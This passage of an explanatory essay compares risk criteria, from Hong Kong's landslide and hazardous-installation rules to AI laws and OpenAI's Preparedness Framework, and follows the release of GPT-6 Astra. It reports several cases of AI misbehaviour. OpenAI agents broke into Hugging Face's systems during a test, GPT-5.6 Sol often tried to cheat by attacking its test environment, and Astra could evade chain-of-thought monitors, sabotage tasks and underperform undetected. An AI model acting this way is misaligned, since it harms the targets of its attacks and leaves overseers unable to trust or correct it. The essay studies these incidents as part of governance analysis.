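The planner also has only two options, to build the system now or never. If ten years of further research at ordinary growth would make the system safe, the tolerated chance of extinction from building it at once would fall in the published model from 45% to 12% with θ at 1, and from 0.28% to 0.09% with θ at 1.5. A planner who expects research to succeed should therefore accept much less risk than one who expects waiting to achieve nothing.

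## Leaving the region beyond the limit to case-by-case judgement

An authority can end the criterion line at some death toll and leave larger accidents to case-by-case judgement, instead of banning them or applying a formula. A small chance of a million deaths is then neither permitted nor forbidden in advance. Hong Kong's government, which had set a ceiling of 1,000 deaths for gas and chlorine stores, considered this approach for part of its landslide diagram.

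### Hong Kong's intense-scrutiny region

Many of Hong Kong's housing estates stand below steep natural hillsides, which can shed soil and boulders in heavy rain. In 1997 the government hired the consultants ERM-Hong Kong to propose risk guidelines for these slopes. They reviewed practice in other countries, used the 1993 guidelines for hazardous installations as a benchmark, and recommended two possible diagrams in 1998. Both keep a vertical limit but move it from 1,000 deaths to 5,000. The band between 1,000 and 5,000 deaths is the intense-scrutiny region, where the diagram does not determine whether a risk is tolerable.

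Of the two diagrams, only Option 2 has a broadly acceptable region at the low end, where the risk is so small that nobody needs to take further precautions. Under Option 1, the preferred option, officials considering a tolerable risk must always ask whether some further measure is reasonably practicable.

In 1999 the study's engineers reported that the older ceiling had been used rigidly, which helps to explain the change. A hillside also differs from a chlorine store because planners can refuse a permit for a store or insist on a smaller tank, but a slope above an existing estate is already there. A hard limit at 1,000 deaths could force the government to clear the estate or rebuild the slope at almost any cost.

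Suppose a landslide could kill 2,000 people once in 10 million years. The rule for hazardous installations would make this unacceptable, because the frequency is 100 times the floor. Under the landslide guidelines, someone has to decide whether to accept the risk. A cost-benefit calculation is little help, because the expected deaths are 0.0002 per year, worth £200 a year at HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million per death, which is too little to justify building even a drain. A careful official would want to know, for example, how well geologists understand the slope, whether residents would get a warning, and whether a cheap measure could keep the debris away from the largest blocks.

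Neither diagram shows who that official is. The Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Landslide Risk Management and the Role of Quantitative Risk Assessment Techniques* (2025) reproduces both but does not name a decision-maker for the intense-scrutiny region or list the evidence that person should have. It does acknowledge that setting risk criteria is "by no means a scientific matter alone" and involves social and political considerations.

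If nobody decides a case, the outcome depends on whether the estate has already been built. A new estate below the slope needs approval, so it cannot go ahead without a decision, but the residents of an old estate remain at risk until somebody acts. A rule that leaves cases open therefore needs a default for when no decision is made, and this default matters most when officials are busy or the evidence is unclear.

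The government intended to try the guidelines in studies of particular hillsides, consult engineers widely, and then settle on a final version. The Secretary for Works endorsed this staged approach. In August 2025, 27 years after the study, the Geotechnical Engineering Office still described the guidelines as interim and offered both options.

The US Army Corps of Engineers takes a similar approach to its dams. A sloping line on its diagram limits the risk of most failures. For failures that are very unlikely but could kill more than 1,000 people, the Corps calls for an official review of the benefits and risks. This at least identifies part of the evidence to consider. A large dam may provide flood protection to the same towns that its failure would destroy, and a reviewer can weigh that protection against the risk of failure, which a ceiling does not allow.

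### Lower bounds in AI law

AI rules also leave the largest death tolls to case-by-case judgement, but mostly because they define catastrophe by a minimum number of casualties and set no upper limit. In California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, but doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, but the law lets them decide what level of risk to accept.

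The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a similar choice. A company that signs it must define tiers of risk, based mainly on what its models can do, and explain how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. The code sets no death toll or yearly frequency at which a company must stop.

Companies have set higher thresholds of harm than the American laws. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is roughly the size at which Hong Kong judges accidents at gas stores intolerable at any frequency. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that other safety measures cover smaller harms. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars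 in damage as its example of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's framework, like OpenAI's, relies on capability thresholds.

| Rule | Death toll named | Frequency stated? | Does a larger toll change the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | Ceiling at 1,000 | Yes | Yes, at every point up to the ceiling |
| Hong Kong, landslides | Scrutiny from 1,000, limit at 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
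| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | No | Not above the minimum |
| EU code of practice | None | No | Only if the company's own tiers provide for it |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | No | Not directly |

OpenAI's duties depend on two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it also needs safeguards during development.

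In biology, a High model could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, which would raise the F-N curve. A Critical model could help an expert create something new that is as dangerous as the worst known agents, which could extend the curve to the right. OpenAI mentions "millions of deaths" here, the only toll in its thresholds above the thousands in its definition. In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold refers to a possible catastrophe but gives no death toll.

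A very high possible death toll doesn't guarantee stricter treatment. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five conditions: someone can describe how AI would lead to the harm, the relevant capability can be measured, the harm is severe, it was impossible in that form with the tools of about 2021, and it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI lists nuclear weapons only as a subject for research, although one such weapon could kill far more people than its definition of severe harm requires. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the danger on its own. By contrast, a regulator with a consequence ceiling would become more cautious about an enormous accident that nobody could measure.

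### Who decides at OpenAI

In Hong Kong, the owner of a chlorine store applies for permission and officials decide. OpenAI fills both roles for its own models, subject to any legal requirements. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reads two reports on each model the framework covers. One gives the results of capability tests, and the other lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk.

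The group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group can choose whether to consult outside experts.

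If a model reaches the Critical level, the default, at least on paper, is for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes the standard, so it can end the halt without outside agreement. The 2025 framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Until it did, the Critical tier, much like Hong Kong's intense-scrutiny region, had a boundary but little guidance for decisions inside it.

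OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less when a similar system is available elsewhere. Applied to chlorine, the same reasoning could justify a weaker rule for a new store because there is already a dangerous one across the harbour.

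California's law requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the framework's exact wording can have legal consequences. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When a regulator enforces limits that companies write themselves, it has the strongest case against the company with the clearest limit, which gives other companies a reason to stay vague.

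A reviewer's error rate limits how much case-by-case judgement can achieve. Suppose 1 in 100 models submitted for review is dangerous enough to cause a disaster, and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these. One submission in 1,000 is then a dangerous model that gets through. After 50 submissions, the chance that at least one has got through is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A second reviewer who also catches nine out of ten, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would reduce this to about 0.5%. If both reviewers work for the same company, use the same tests and want the same release date, their mistakes are probably related. This is an argument for outside review even if everyone inside the company is competent and honest.

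### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to use its top tier, Critical, in the summer of 2026, while preparing a model called Astra. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

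On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). It paused work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls and let other work continue.

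The framework's wording leaves open whether this was the halt it required, because it does not set a minimum length for a halt or require anyone outside OpenAI to approve the new standard. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and that it was specifying stronger controls as the framework demanded. A critic could reply that OpenAI wrote the standard in the same week it learned it might need one, which gave nobody time to examine it.

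A separate incident in July added to the pressure, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

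OpenAI also described a strict default for its internal monitoring. If an automated monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The pause rule covers individual activities, not the decision to release a model.

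OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's most capable broadly deployed model.

The company had strong evidence of the danger. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands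 on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

The case for release rested on safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and stay within the limits of its task, and added monitors that can stop suspicious activity. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems.

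### A trigger for scrutiny

The Critical tier did not act as a consequence ceiling. When Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI added tests, controls and restrictions, then approved the release. The company's announcements give neither a maximum death toll nor a yearly frequency for an attack using Astra.

Some of the results look like frequencies but do not answer the same question. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attacker made ten such attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed is

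1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would face automated filters and the risk of losing the account. Still, the calculation shows why a high refusal rate does not by itself make an attack rare. A regulator would also need to know how many people try, how often the other safeguards stop them, and how many deaths a successful attack would cause.

Another test examined whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of tests in one setting. Astra never tried. This is a large improvement and responds directly to the Hugging Face incident. However, the test covers a type of failure that OpenAI already knew about. The judges in Hong Kong's aviation fuel case rejected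 an assessment because it relied on a list of foreseen causes.

One safeguard had become weaker: OpenAI's monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. According to OpenAI's launch statement, Astra can control this text better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks, and it could underperform on purpose without detection. OpenAI replied that the findings came mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

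An advantage of case-by-case judgement over a fixed limit is that a reviewer can weigh better behaviour against weaker monitoring. But outsiders cannot tell from the result how much weight each received. They cannot tell, for example, whether Astra would still have been released if its monitorability had fallen twice as far. A published criterion would settle this before the company had spent months and a great deal of money on the model.

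Restricting access to the model's strongest functions makes an attack less frequent because fewer people can misuse them, but the worst attack by someone who gets access could be just as large. A smaller tank, by contrast, lowers the number of people an accident can kill. On an F-N diagram, most of OpenAI's safeguards would lower the curve without reducing the maximum number of deaths it shows. The exceptions are measures that interrupt an attack before the damage spreads.

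The framework was out of date by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In its statements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI described many new safeguards, but it judged Astra under the existing framework and did not announce a new edition. The scrutiny was real, but OpenAI was still working out its standard for Critical models while applying it.

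### Later Critical models and one delay

In *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026), OpenAI announced a version of Astra trained to find software flaws and test how attackers could exploit them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI classified this model as Critical too. The company initially gave access to selected customers in another programme, Daybreak Red, and planned to extend it to the rest.

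The model had clear benefits. Researchers used it to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, many of which Mozilla, its maker, has fixed. They also developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. A ceiling on capability would have kept the model from people who repair software as well as those who attack it.

In a test like the one for Astra, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking a target outside its assigned task 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions, and 100% of the time with them. If a million tasks were as tempting as the test, a 0.07% failure rate would mean 700 unauthorised attacks. This figure shows how far the best available measurements are from one in a billion. It is not an estimate of disasters, because ordinary tasks are less tempting and most such attacks would kill nobody.

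Scrutiny has also led OpenAI to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company reported that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Developers must also prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

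The delay is good evidence that a case-by-case review can stop a model, but OpenAI made the decision and could reverse it. The company writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements and that the board committee oversees them, so the final decision stays inside the company.

### Proposals for a limit that moves

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies choose a tolerable level of risk and use it to set their capability thresholds. Reviewers judging case by case could also use such a level. They could ask whether Astra's safeguards keep the chance of thousands of deaths below, say, 1 in 10,000 per year, and record where their estimate is weakest. They would still have to make the decision themselves, but the number would make it easier to compare two decisions and to see whether reviewers had asked for stronger evidence when the possible toll was larger.

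InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want common safety standards to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Before a model passes a set limit, its developer would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as people gain confidence in those safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly well-intentioned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

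This combines a temporary ceiling with an intense-scrutiny region. A developer may continue until it reaches the limit, where it must stop and make its case, and it could not go further without explicit approval. Unlike Hong Kong's ceiling, the limit would rise with each successful case, allowing a more capable system than the last.

OpenAI proposes to set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, then

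perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it automatically, without having the model do anything dangerous during the test.

Perplexity is also a very indirect measure of a potential death toll. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack a power grid if one can reason for longer. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

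For the first limit, OpenAI suggests judging developers mainly on whether people can monitor what the model is doing. That would test the safeguard that had weakened in Astra. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass people, but their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Until somebody settles that, a developer that reaches a limit doesn't have to make its case to any outside authority.
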